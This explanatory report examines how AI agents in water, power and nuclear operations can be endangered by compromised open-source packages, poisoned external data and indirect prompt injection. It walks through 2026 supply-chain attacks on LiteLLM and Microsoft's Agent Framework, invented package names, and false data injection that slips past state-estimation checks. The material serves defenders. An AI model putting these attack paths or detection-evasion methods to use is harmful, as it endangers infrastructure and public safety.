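# Risks of AI agents in safety-critical infrastructure that depends on open-source libraries and external data

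## Infrastructure control systems, AI agents and where they meet

Power grids, waterworks, railways and gas plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Failures can injure people. A reservoir that runs dry leaves fire hydrants without water, and a pump that pushes too hard can burst a main under a street. Over the past two years, some companies that run these systems have begun adding AI agents to their operations. An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are software functions the agent can call, such as a database query, a work order or a command to equipment.

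Agents commonly run on open-source code that the operator did not write. They read data from outside the company and use tools to act on their conclusions. The code, data and tools can each fail on their own, and one failure can cause or worsen another. The result could be a bad report or a burst water main, depending largely on where the agent operates in the control system.

### From sensor to screen

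In a reservoir filled by a pump, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. This is commonly a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that runs the same short program many times a second. The program compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value. If the level is below the setpoint, the PLC starts the pump or speeds it up. The level rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. This loop runs without human involvement and keeps working if the connection to head office goes down.

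Operators work a layer above the PLCs. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers readings from many controllers, often across a whole city or region, while a distributed control system (DCS) does a similar job inside one plant. Operators watch a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen showing tanks, pumps and alarms, and a database called a historian stores the readings over time. When operators want a fuller reservoir, they usually enter a new setpoint and leave the PLC to reach it, rather than switching the pump on themselves. Most human decisions reach the equipment this way, and it is the obvious route for an agent's decisions too.

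A safety instrumented system operates separately from the control loop and brings equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. For example, if the pressure climbs too high, it shuts off the pump regardless of the PLC's commands. It does not optimise the process. It has its own sensors and logic because a faulty shared sensor could give both systems the same bad reading. Small waterworks often use something simpler, such as a pressure switch wired directly into the pump's power supply.

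Safety in this sense differs from security. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries, uses "safety" only for functional safety, meaning physical safety around systems that can harm people or property. It uses "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. For example, the theft of a customer database is a security failure that physically hurts nobody, while a relief valve of the wrong size is a safety failure even if no intruder is involved.

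AI agents make it harder to separate attacks from accidents. An agent might send a dangerous setpoint because somebody manipulated it or because the model made a mistake, and either could burst a pipe. But a defence against manipulation may do nothing to prevent mistakes. For example, encryption protects a command on its way to the pump whether or not the command is correct.

### The Purdue levels

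Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts devices into levels from the physical process at the bottom to the business offices at the top. CISA and its partners use the model to show where AI is already used, or might be, in critical infrastructure.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, actuators | Mainly a source of data, for training predictive models or spotting unusual readings |
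| 1: Local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained predictive models on some modern controllers, for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, HMIs | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
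| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Business IT | AI agents and LLMs for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

At level 3 and below, CISA and its partners mostly find predictive machine learning, which takes in measurements and outputs a number or a category, such as the chance that a generator will fail within 30 days. LLMs are typically found at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. An LLM takes in text and outputs text, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different days, which is a bigger problem in a controller than in a draft memo.

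The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show what companies have actually installed. The guidance is also voluntary. A Purdue level describes where a program runs, but the program may be able to reach systems at other levels. For example, an agent on an office server at level 4 with a tool that writes to the SCADA system effectively acts at level 2, unless network separation stops it.

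### Inside an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four allied countries, lists the parts of an LLM-based agent: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. An agent also needs orchestration code, which developers call a framework or a harness, to connect these parts.

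Suppose an operator asks an agent for tomorrow's pump schedule. The orchestration code assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions, notes from memory and a description of each available tool. The model responds with text, which may name a tool and the values to pass to it, such as the weather service and the next 24 hours. If it does, the orchestration code extracts these, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final schedule or the code reaches a limit on the number of steps. The model only produces text, which ordinary software turns into queries or commands.

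Much of that ordinary software is open source. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory, scientists already use LLM agents to run instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) advises teams to consider an existing open-source harness before writing their own. One candidate is Pi, which developers extend with packages from public repositories. These extensions run with the permissions of the person who started the program, so a careless or malicious one could do anything on the computer that person could do. Du and colleagues therefore want third-party code reviewed and constrained before anyone connects it to instrument controls.

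Each package may need other packages. A dependency is software that a program needs to run, whether the developer included it directly or it came with something else. Agents also depend on more than code. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate an AI system, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), the document collections the system searches, the orchestration libraries, the cloud services and the channels that deliver updates. If many utilities use the same stack, a single compromise can reach all of them.

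External data is anything an agent reads that its operator did not write or measure under its own control, such as forecasts, vendor bulletins and web pages. Thapa and colleagues sketch an assistant for a transmission operator that retrieves engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor advisories and internal procedures. The operator's own staff wrote the tickets and procedures, but the advisories came from outside. When the model runs, all of this text is in one long prompt, and nothing physically marks a sentence from a vendor's website as less trustworthy than one from the control room. This is why the agencies warn that a web search can bring in an indirect prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction.

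### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented use of AI agents in electricity is at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines must ask it before taking equipment out of service, and it receives more than 700 new requests a day. Checking them takes roughly 40 hours of analysts' time. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro) describes a set of cooperating agents, now in use, that processes more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes. One agent writes the nightly report and flags anomalies, another answers questions about operating procedures with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts.

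The system advises, and human reviewers keep the final authority. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who work for the operator, promised this at the pilot stage, writing in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the AI's suggestions would "remain advisory". Khuhro is a senior vice president at the company that built the system, so the numbers call for some caution. The eight minutes also don't replace the 40 hours, because people still review the requests afterwards, and Khuhro gives no figure for how often the agents miss a problem.

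Nuclear operators have kept AI agents further from the equipment. Southern Nuclear, which runs reactors in the southeastern United States, has let employees build agents on Microsoft's Copilot. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025), an account by a company communications manager, describes one that searches past equipment problems, one that looks up safety procedures and one that helps staff draft improvement plans. All of these agents are advisory and run in office software.

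The same goes for the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the start-up Atomic Canyon and several industry bodies launched for the US nuclear fleet on 18 August 2026. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool — with Nvidia backing* (2026), it helps plant operators get through large amounts of documentation. It grew out of a tool at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, which The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) also describes as a way to help workers navigate technical documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* notes that the models behind NIVA's search are open source and hosted on the public repository Hugging Face. A wrong answer from NIVA could matter only if a worker relied on it.

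At Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, by contrast, several coordinated AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas, with no operator approving each action, according to the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa (2025). Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and integrated them with the existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. The company's initial results include a 10% to 15% reduction in the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. They fit the broad definition of an agent, but because they contain no language model, a deceptively worded vendor bulletin cannot manipulate them.

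To find an LLM agent that acts on equipment, one has to look outside the utilities. The Advanced Light Source at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California is a synchrotron, a ring of magnets that steers electrons to make intense X-rays for research. Thorsten Hellert and colleagues, in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025), present their Accelerator Assistant as the first multi-agent system built on language models at a working synchrotron. A physicist describes an experiment in plain English, and the system picks the relevant signals out of more than 230,000, writes a plan, turns the plan into code and runs it. In a demonstration described in Berkeley Lab's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments*, it moved the gap of a magnetic device through 30 positions in both directions, took five measurements at each and plotted the effect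 on the electron beam. Staff can review the plan before the system acts on the hardware, and the code runs in an isolated environment with strict rules on what it may write. A synchrotron is expensive and hazardous, but a failed experiment there does not cut off a city's water.

There is no known documented case of an LLM agent writing to the controllers of a public power, water, transport or nuclear operator. This is limited reassurance, because companies publish what they are proud of, and public accounts from transport operators seem to be missing altogether. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that AI is moving from supporting roles into the control loop and that some companies are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee names no operators, and runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial systems. The utilities themselves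 may not have a clear view of what their AI systems do. An expert interviewed for *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did.

### A city water utility

The water example is a simulation, whereas the electricity example has been deployed. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that LLMs should not choose pump speeds directly, because they may propose actions that are physically impossible or break a limit, produce poor solutions and respond too slowly. In its design, an LLM instead reads about events and weather in each part of a town and rates the coming demand for water on a five-step scale. A separate machine-learning program uses those ratings and the state of the network to set the pumps and valves. The LLM component runs on LangChain, an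 open-source framework.

On a simulated network of 97 nodes, the best version used 0.85 megawatt-hours of electricity per hour, compared with 2.96 for the same kind of optimiser without the LLM's ratings. Pressure fell below the lower limit of 20 psi (pounds per square inch) in about 15% of cases, compared with 18% without the LLM. The 15% rate is nearly five times the rate under the simulator's simple built-in rules, but those rules are a poor baseline because they let pressure exceed the upper limit of 100 psi more than 90% of the time. ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, also wrote the example event descriptions to match given levels of demand, so real notices may be harder to interpret.

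The split also offers less protection than it appears to. The LLM's rating affects how the pumps run without a person checking it first, even though the LLM never specifies a pump speed itself.

The running example from here on is a fictional city utility that pumps treated water up to two hilltop reservoirs, from which it flows down to homes and hydrants. Pumping is cheapest at night, and hot days raise demand, so the utility has to decide each day when to run the pumps and how full to keep the reservoirs. It gives this job to an LLM agent. The agent reads the reservoir levels from the utility's own sensors. It also reads three kinds of external data: weather forecasts, electricity prices and bulletins from the pumps' manufacturer. The agent runs on an open-source framework, which depends on many other packages whose code no one at the utility has read.

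In version A, the agent only proposes a schedule. An operator reviews it and, if it seems sensible, types the setpoints into the SCADA system. Version B has the same code, data and model, but the agent has one more tool, which writes the setpoints itself, and the PLCs start following them within seconds.

When the agent is stopped, the utility falls back on its older, simpler automation, in which the PLCs start the pumps when a reservoir drops to a fixed level and stop them at a higher one. A separate pressure switch cuts the pumps at 100 psi, regardless of who or what set the schedule. No similar device protects against a reservoir slowly emptying over a hot afternoon, which instead triggers an alarm on the operator's screen.

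## How compromised or flawed open-source code reaches an agent

The engineer who sets up the water utility's agent types one command to install the framework. Within about a minute, the computer has downloaded code written by dozens of strangers, and that code runs with the same permissions as the agent. Usually nothing goes wrong, but in 2026 attackers got malware into popular packages for building agents at least three times, including twice into the same package. Each time, the malware stayed on the main public registry for less than three hours.

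### From the maintainer to the installed package

The maintainers of an open-source package decide which changes go into its code. They keep the source in a public repository, usually on GitHub. To release a new version, they start a build pipeline, which automatically copies the source, tests it, scans it for security problems, packs it into a file and uploads the file to a registry. For Python, the programming language most agent frameworks use, the registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI). The upload requires a credential, often a token, which is a long string of characters that works like a password.

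PyPI does not check that an uploaded file matches the package's public source code, so anyone who holds a package's upload token can publish different code under its real name. This makes the token a good target for a supply-chain compromise, an attack that alters software before it reaches users, who then install it as genuine.

When an engineer installs a framework, the installer also downloads the packages the framework requires, then the packages those require, and so on. Developers call the indirectly required packages transitive dependencies. If a framework needs 12 packages and each of those needs five more, one request installs up to 73 packages. Many packages set only a minimum version for their dependencies, such as "1.26 or later", and the installer then picks the newest, so the same command can install different code from one day to the next.

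Unintentional flaws spread the same way. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Part of the kit would run any command that reached it. LiteLLM, a project built on the kit, had to fix its own product, although an attacker would have needed a valid key to exploit the flaw there.

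Malicious code in a package can change what an agent does by altering the data that goes into or comes out of the model. In the utility's agent, it could change a reservoir level before the number enters the prompt, or change a setpoint after the model has chosen it. The model's output would look sensible in either case. The three attacks in 2026 were simpler and stole passwords and keys.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

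LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call more than 100 language models through a single interface. Developers and their automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times in a typical week, and many agent frameworks and tools include it.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that looks for known flaws in software, which LiteLLM's pipeline ran as a routine check. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's service accounts to publish a poisoned version, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also moved 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, so they pointed to the poisoned code. A project that specified an older version by its label could therefore still get the malware.

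LiteLLM's pipeline had not pinned Trivy to a specific version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, describe two other weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing releases. The poisoned scanner could therefore read the PyPI token, even though scanning does not require permission to publish.

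At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The public source on GitHub stayed clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the malware. The first version hid the malware in LiteLLM's gateway, the component that passes requests to models. The second also added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran with any Python program on the same installation, even one that never used LiteLLM.

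According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched files and settings for database passwords, keys to cloud accounts and servers, and any other secrets, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. It also installed a backdoor, so deleting the package was not enough to clean a machine. Schaumann (2026) warned other security specialists about the backdoor the next day in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

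A programming error exposed the attack. The malware started a new copy of Python, which read the start-up file and started another copy, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* credits the discovery to a researcher named McMahon, whose machine froze. LiteLLM had been installed automatically as a transitive dependency of an MCP plug-in for the code editor Cursor. Without the error, the discovery might have taken much longer.

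Published accounts disagree on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's maintainers say about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when the registry stops offering a package. PyPI's figure is more believable. A 40-minute window would have ended at 11:19, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the discovery at 11:48, and PyPI received its first report about ten minutes later. The maintainers themselves advise anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 to check which version they got.

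During the attack, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. The package as a whole normally gets roughly 1,700 downloads a minute. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations take the newest version.

It is harder to say how many organisations were exposed. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number at more than 2,500, with 434,000 software pipelines, but it is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and does not represent the OECD's official view. PyPI served the malicious file some 119,000 times, so 434,000 pipelines cannot each have downloaded it from there. The pipeline figure may count those that used LiteLLM in some form, whether or not they received the malware.

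### The same project again, in October

After March, LiteLLM replaced its permanent PyPI token with short-lived credentials, separated the steps of its pipeline and began signing its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software. On 21 October, attackers published malware through the improved pipeline.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to May, when somebody at the company mistakenly put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that the agents used to submit code. The token belonged to the owner of the GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's rights.

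From there the attacker collected two engineers' tokens and pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the source. A release normally needed approval from a device kept in the company's office, but that week the company had let any two engineers start and approve a release, to get fixes out faster. The attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's to approve it.

The compromised LiteLLM release was on PyPI for a little under two hours. The container images stayed up almost an hour longer because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals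 do this to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in resulting from the release.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework, November 2026

Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source framework for building and coordinating agents, similar to the one in the water example. Engineers usually install it through a meta-package, which contains little code of its own and mainly installs the framework's other packages. On 17 November, somebody published two malicious versions of the meta-package.

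Two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework appeared on PyPI, 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. Both were gone by about 21:30, according to Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for Wiz. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts their removal nearer to 21:20. Although Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company's scanner caught each version within three minutes, the first stayed up for more than half an hour.

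As with LiteLLM, the malware ran every time Python started, whether or not the program used the framework. It mainly targeted Microsoft's Azure cloud and build pipelines. It copied stored passwords and also requested new access tokens from the cloud platform, which issues them to any program on a trusted machine. Changing the stored passwords does not affect those tokens, according to the security company SafeDep, quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). The second version also took tokens from GitHub's pipelines and used different file names, so a search for traces of the first version would have missed it.

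The damage was probably much smaller than in LiteLLM's case. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 240 an hour, and the attackers sent the stolen data to a free account on a public web service that accepts only 100 submissions. Read found that the account had received at most 50. Even 50 could be serious, because one submission can contain the keys to a company's whole cloud account.

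How the attackers got permission to publish remains unexplained. The public source contained no malicious code and no matching release, which suggests that the attackers built the first file elsewhere and uploaded it directly, as in the March attack on LiteLLM. Microsoft confirmed on 25 November that it had not authorised either version. It had closed the framework's GitHub repository as a precaution and gave no date for reopening it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). Microsoft told affected companies to rebuild their systems and replace any credentials that the malware might have reached.

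If the water utility had rebuilt its agent that evening, the attackers could have obtained the agent's key to the weather service, its password for the database of reservoir readings and, in version B, the login that lets it write setpoints. The pumps would have kept running as before, and the danger would have come later, from whatever the attackers could do with those credentials.

### Tools, extensions and packages that do not exist

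Compromised code can reach any software through its dependencies, but agents add other routes, including the tools they use. A utility might download an MCP server, a small program that gives an agent access to something like a weather service, from an unknown developer. The tool could work properly for a year and then, after an update, start sending a copy of every request to a stranger. The forecasts would still be correct, so nobody would have much reason to check the tool. Extensions to agent harnesses, such as Pi, carry the same risk.

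Some tools run on their maker's computers rather than the utility's. The maker, or an attacker who breaks into those computers, can change what such a tool does without the utility installing anything, even if the utility has fixed the version number it uses.

An agent may also install packages while it works. Many agents can write and run code, and if the electricity market publishes its prices in an unfamiliar file format, the agent might download a library to read the file. No engineer chose that library, and it is not on the list of packages the utility approved when it set up the agent.

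Language models sometimes invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and fill the package with malware, which the next agent that tries to use the name will install. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. At least 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back all ten times. This consistency makes the attack practical, because an attacker can find the names by prompting the same model.

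Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. A lower rate could still matter, since agents now write far more code and may install packages without a person reading the name. PyPI can't be expected to catch every fake either, because it receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies heavily on outside researchers to report the bad ones.

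### Updating at once or waiting

All three attacks hit people who installed a release within hours of its publication. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked all three attacks.

But releases also fix flaws, and a utility that waits keeps running the flawed version. In March, for example, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. It later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a serious flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which let an attacker inject commands into the database. Anyone who followed the advice by staying on 1.82.6 and never upgraded avoided the malware but remained exposed to this attack.

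By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

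Maintainers are struggling to keep up with reported flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about. So for many flaws, even a utility that wants to act quickly has no update to install.

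A hypothetical calculation shows the trade-off between the two risks. All its rates are illustrative except the 1.4%. Suppose attackers poison two releases a year among the hundreds of packages in the water utility's agent, and the utility rebuilds the agent once a day from the newest releases its waiting period allows. Suppose also that 95% of poisoned releases are removed within two and a half hours, so a daily rebuild has about a 10% chance of installing each of these. The other 5% go unnoticed for more than a week, including 1% of the total that go unnoticed for more than 90 days. With no waiting period, the utility can expect to install 2 × (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.29 poisoned releases a year. A seven-day waiting period lets through only the 5%, which reduces the expected number to 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. A 90-day waiting period reduces it to 2 × 0.01 = 0.02.

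Now suppose that researchers publish 100 flaws a year in the same packages, each with a fix on the same day, and that attackers exploit 1.4% of them, or 1.4 flaws a year. Suppose also that each day the utility leaves one of these exploited flaws unpatched brings a 0.2% chance of a break-in. A seven-day delay in patching then leads to an expected 1.4 × 7 × 0.002 ≈ 0.02 break-ins a year, and a 90-day delay leads to 0.25.

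| Delay before installing | Poisoned releases installed per year | Break-ins through known flaws per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 7 days | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 90 days | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

*Illustrative rates, not measurements. The total treats both kinds of incident as equally bad.*

A one-week delay is best in this example, but that depends on the daily chance of a break-in. If that chance is ten times higher, at 2%, the seven-day total rises to 0.30 and waiting no longer helps. If it is ten times lower, perhaps because the agent is on a network outsiders can hardly reach, the 90-day total falls to about 0.05 and the longest delay is best. A utility therefore can't choose a delay sensibly without knowing who could reach the agent.

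AI may be raising the daily chance of exploitation. LiteLLM (2026) argues that once a fix is public, attackers with AI agents can immediately use it to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. The company now releases fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first and publishes them later. This helps organisations with access to that registry, but everyone else unknowingly runs the flawed version for a little longer.

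A utility can avoid much of the dilemma by waiting a week before installing ordinary releases but installing security fixes at once. Two common update programs, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. An attacker could try to pass off a poisoned release as an urgent fix, so it makes sense for a person to confirm that the flaw is real before the utility skips the wait.

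Plants have good reasons to install updates more slowly than this. Updating a controller can mean stopping the equipment it runs, and a waterworks or power station may have only a few planned shutdowns a year. The manufacturer may refuse to support a configuration it has not tested. Engineers also want to test the update on a copy of the system first, if they have one, because a bad update can stop a pump just as an attacker can. Much of the equipment is decades old, and some of it no longer receives updates.

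Few of these reasons apply to an agent on an office server. The water utility can update the agent in version A on any weekday, because the worst result is a day without a proposed schedule. In version B, an update to the agent also changes the system that controls the pumps, so engineers will want to test it as they would any other change to that system. Direct control therefore makes the agent slower to fix as well as more dangerous when compromised.

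### Pins, signatures, inventories and internal registries

A utility has several ways to control which code it installs. They would have worked quite differently in the three attacks.

| Measure | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Agent Framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions for every package | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Signed provenance | Could have exposed it, but LiteLLM did not yet use it | Passed as genuine | Could have exposed it, if earlier releases carried it |
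| Software bill of materials | Not blocked, but quicker to trace | Not blocked, but quicker to trace | Not blocked, but quicker to trace |
| Vetted internal registry | Blocked, unless it copied new releases automatically | Same | Same |

Fixing exact versions, or pinning, is the cheapest of these measures and has the best record. In March, it protected users of LiteLLM's official container image, whose makers had pinned the packages inside. If a utility pins only the framework, the packages that the framework directly or indirectly depends on can still change, so the utility needs a lock file, which lists every package at every level. The file should also record a hash for each package, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anybody alters them. A version label is weaker because attackers can move it to poisoned code, as they did in the Trivy attack. A pin protects only until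 the next update, when somebody has to decide whether the new version is safe.

Signed provenance helps with that decision. It is a tamper-evident record, attached to a release, of the source code and pipeline that produced it. In March, the attackers uploaded their files without using LiteLLM's pipeline, so they couldn't have produced a valid record. The November attackers seem to have done the same. If the project's normal releases had provenance, a user who required it would have rejected such files.

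The October attack shows the limit of provenance, which is good evidence of where a file came from but little evidence of whether it is safe. LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. The signature was valid and correctly identified the pipeline, which an attacker controlled. Since mid-November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, so attackers have no key to steal, but this change would not reveal malware that the pipeline itself signs.

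A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components and versions that a product contains. It doesn't block attacks, but after one it can help the water utility find out whether LiteLLM is somewhere in its agent. Without a list, there may be nobody who knows. With an up-to-date SBOM, an engineer can find out in minutes and start replacing credentials. The time saved could matter a lot, because in October the attacker was testing stolen keys within hours. However, an SBOM from the day of installation misses anything the agent has since downloaded, as well as tools that run on other companies' computers.

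A vetted internal registry limits the agent to packages the utility has approved. The utility adds new packages only after a waiting period and a check, and blocks its machines from downloading from anywhere else. The checks can be simple, since holding each release for three days would have kept out all three attacks. If the agent invents a package name, the installation fails because the registry has no such package. It also fails if the agent tries to add an unapproved library in the middle of a job.

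The drawback is that somebody has to review requests, watch for security fixes and bring the urgent ones in early, and a small waterworks may not have anyone to do it. If nobody does, the internal registry holds back updates for as long as the 90-day delay would, or longer. Such a utility can reduce the work by depending on fewer packages. In May 2026, attackers poisoned more than 170 packages for JavaScript and two for Python, including the official library for calling the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM escaped that attack because its developers had written the few requests they needed themselves instead of using Mistral's library.

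## How false, stale or poisoned data misleads an agent

At eight in the morning, one of the water utility's reservoirs holds 3 metres of water, but the agent reads 5. The reservoir has a surface of 1,000 square metres and the town draws 250 cubic metres an hour from it, so the level falls by 25 centimetres an hour while the pumps are off. If it had started at 5 metres, the reservoir would still hold 1.5 metres at ten in the evening, when electricity gets cheaper, so the agent leaves the pumps off until then and the reservoir runs dry at eight in the evening.

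One wrong number can mislead an agent even when its code is clean and its reasoning is sound. The error can come from a sensor, a feed that has stopped updating, an outside forecast or bulletin, or the reference documents and training text behind the agent's general knowledge. Instructions hidden in the text an agent reads are a separate problem.

### A wrong reading and the residual test

A water-level reading can be too high because the sensor is dirty or badly calibrated, or because somebody altered the value on its way to the agent. Either way, the agent concludes that there is plenty of water. The low-level alarm also stays silent if it uses the same sensor.

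Power grids have a standard check for this, called state estimation. A grid has more sensors than its operator strictly needs, and the surplus makes it possible to test whether the readings agree. The method starts from this equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the true state of the system, and e is the small random error in each reading. H is a table of numbers that gives the reading each sensor should show for any state. The control centre computes the state x̂ that best fits the readings, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the expected ones, Hx̂. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the list of those differences. If its magnitude exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad.

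Suppose the reservoir has two level sensors. The state is a single number, the water level, and each sensor should simply show it. H is then a column of two ones, and x̂ is the average of the two readings. With a threshold of 0.1 metres, the test gives these results:

| Case | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Estimate x̂ | Residual | Length | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 3.01 | 2.99 | 3.00 | +0.01, −0.01 | 0.014 | No |
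| One shifted by 2 m | 5.01 | 2.99 | 4.00 | +1.01, −1.01 | 1.43 | Yes |
| Both shifted by 2 m | 5.01 | 4.99 | 5.00 | +0.01, −0.01 | 0.014 | No |

The test detects a disagreement when one sensor is wrong, but identifying the faulty sensor would require a third. If both sensors are wrong by the same amount, the residual does not change, and the estimate is off by the full 2 metres.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) show in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that any error of the form a = Hc passes the test. The paper gives the full version of a result they first published in 2009. Here c is a false change in the state, and Hc is the change in the readings that a real change of c would cause. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as the old one. In the reservoir example, c is 2 metres and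 a is (2, 2).

An error like this can happen without an attacker. A technician might calibrate both sensors against the same wrong mark on the wall, or both signals might pass through a PLC that applies the wrong scale. A shared PLC also makes an attack easier, because the attacker has to break into only one device instead of two.

### What an undetected attack requires

Real grids have many more sensors, but an attacker may need to tamper with only a few. In simulations of a grid with 300 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect), Liu and colleagues could usually shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount by altering 10 of the 1,122 meters.

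The original proof also assumes that the attacker knows the current layout of the grid and can alter its meters. The layout changes with every maintenance job and is normally available only in control centres, and the meters often stand in protected substations. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) points out that an outsider rarely gets write access to every sensor, and that the altered readings must agree with the untouched ones. The proof also uses a simplified, linear model of the grid. According to the review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), an attack designed on that model is more likely to set off the alarm in a real grid.

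Later work confirms part of this but casts doubt on the rest. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) simulated an estimator that used the full, nonlinear equations. An attacker with complete knowledge shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees without triggering an alarm. In their simpler linear model, an attacker with partial knowledge was the easiest to detect because the altered readings contradicted each other.

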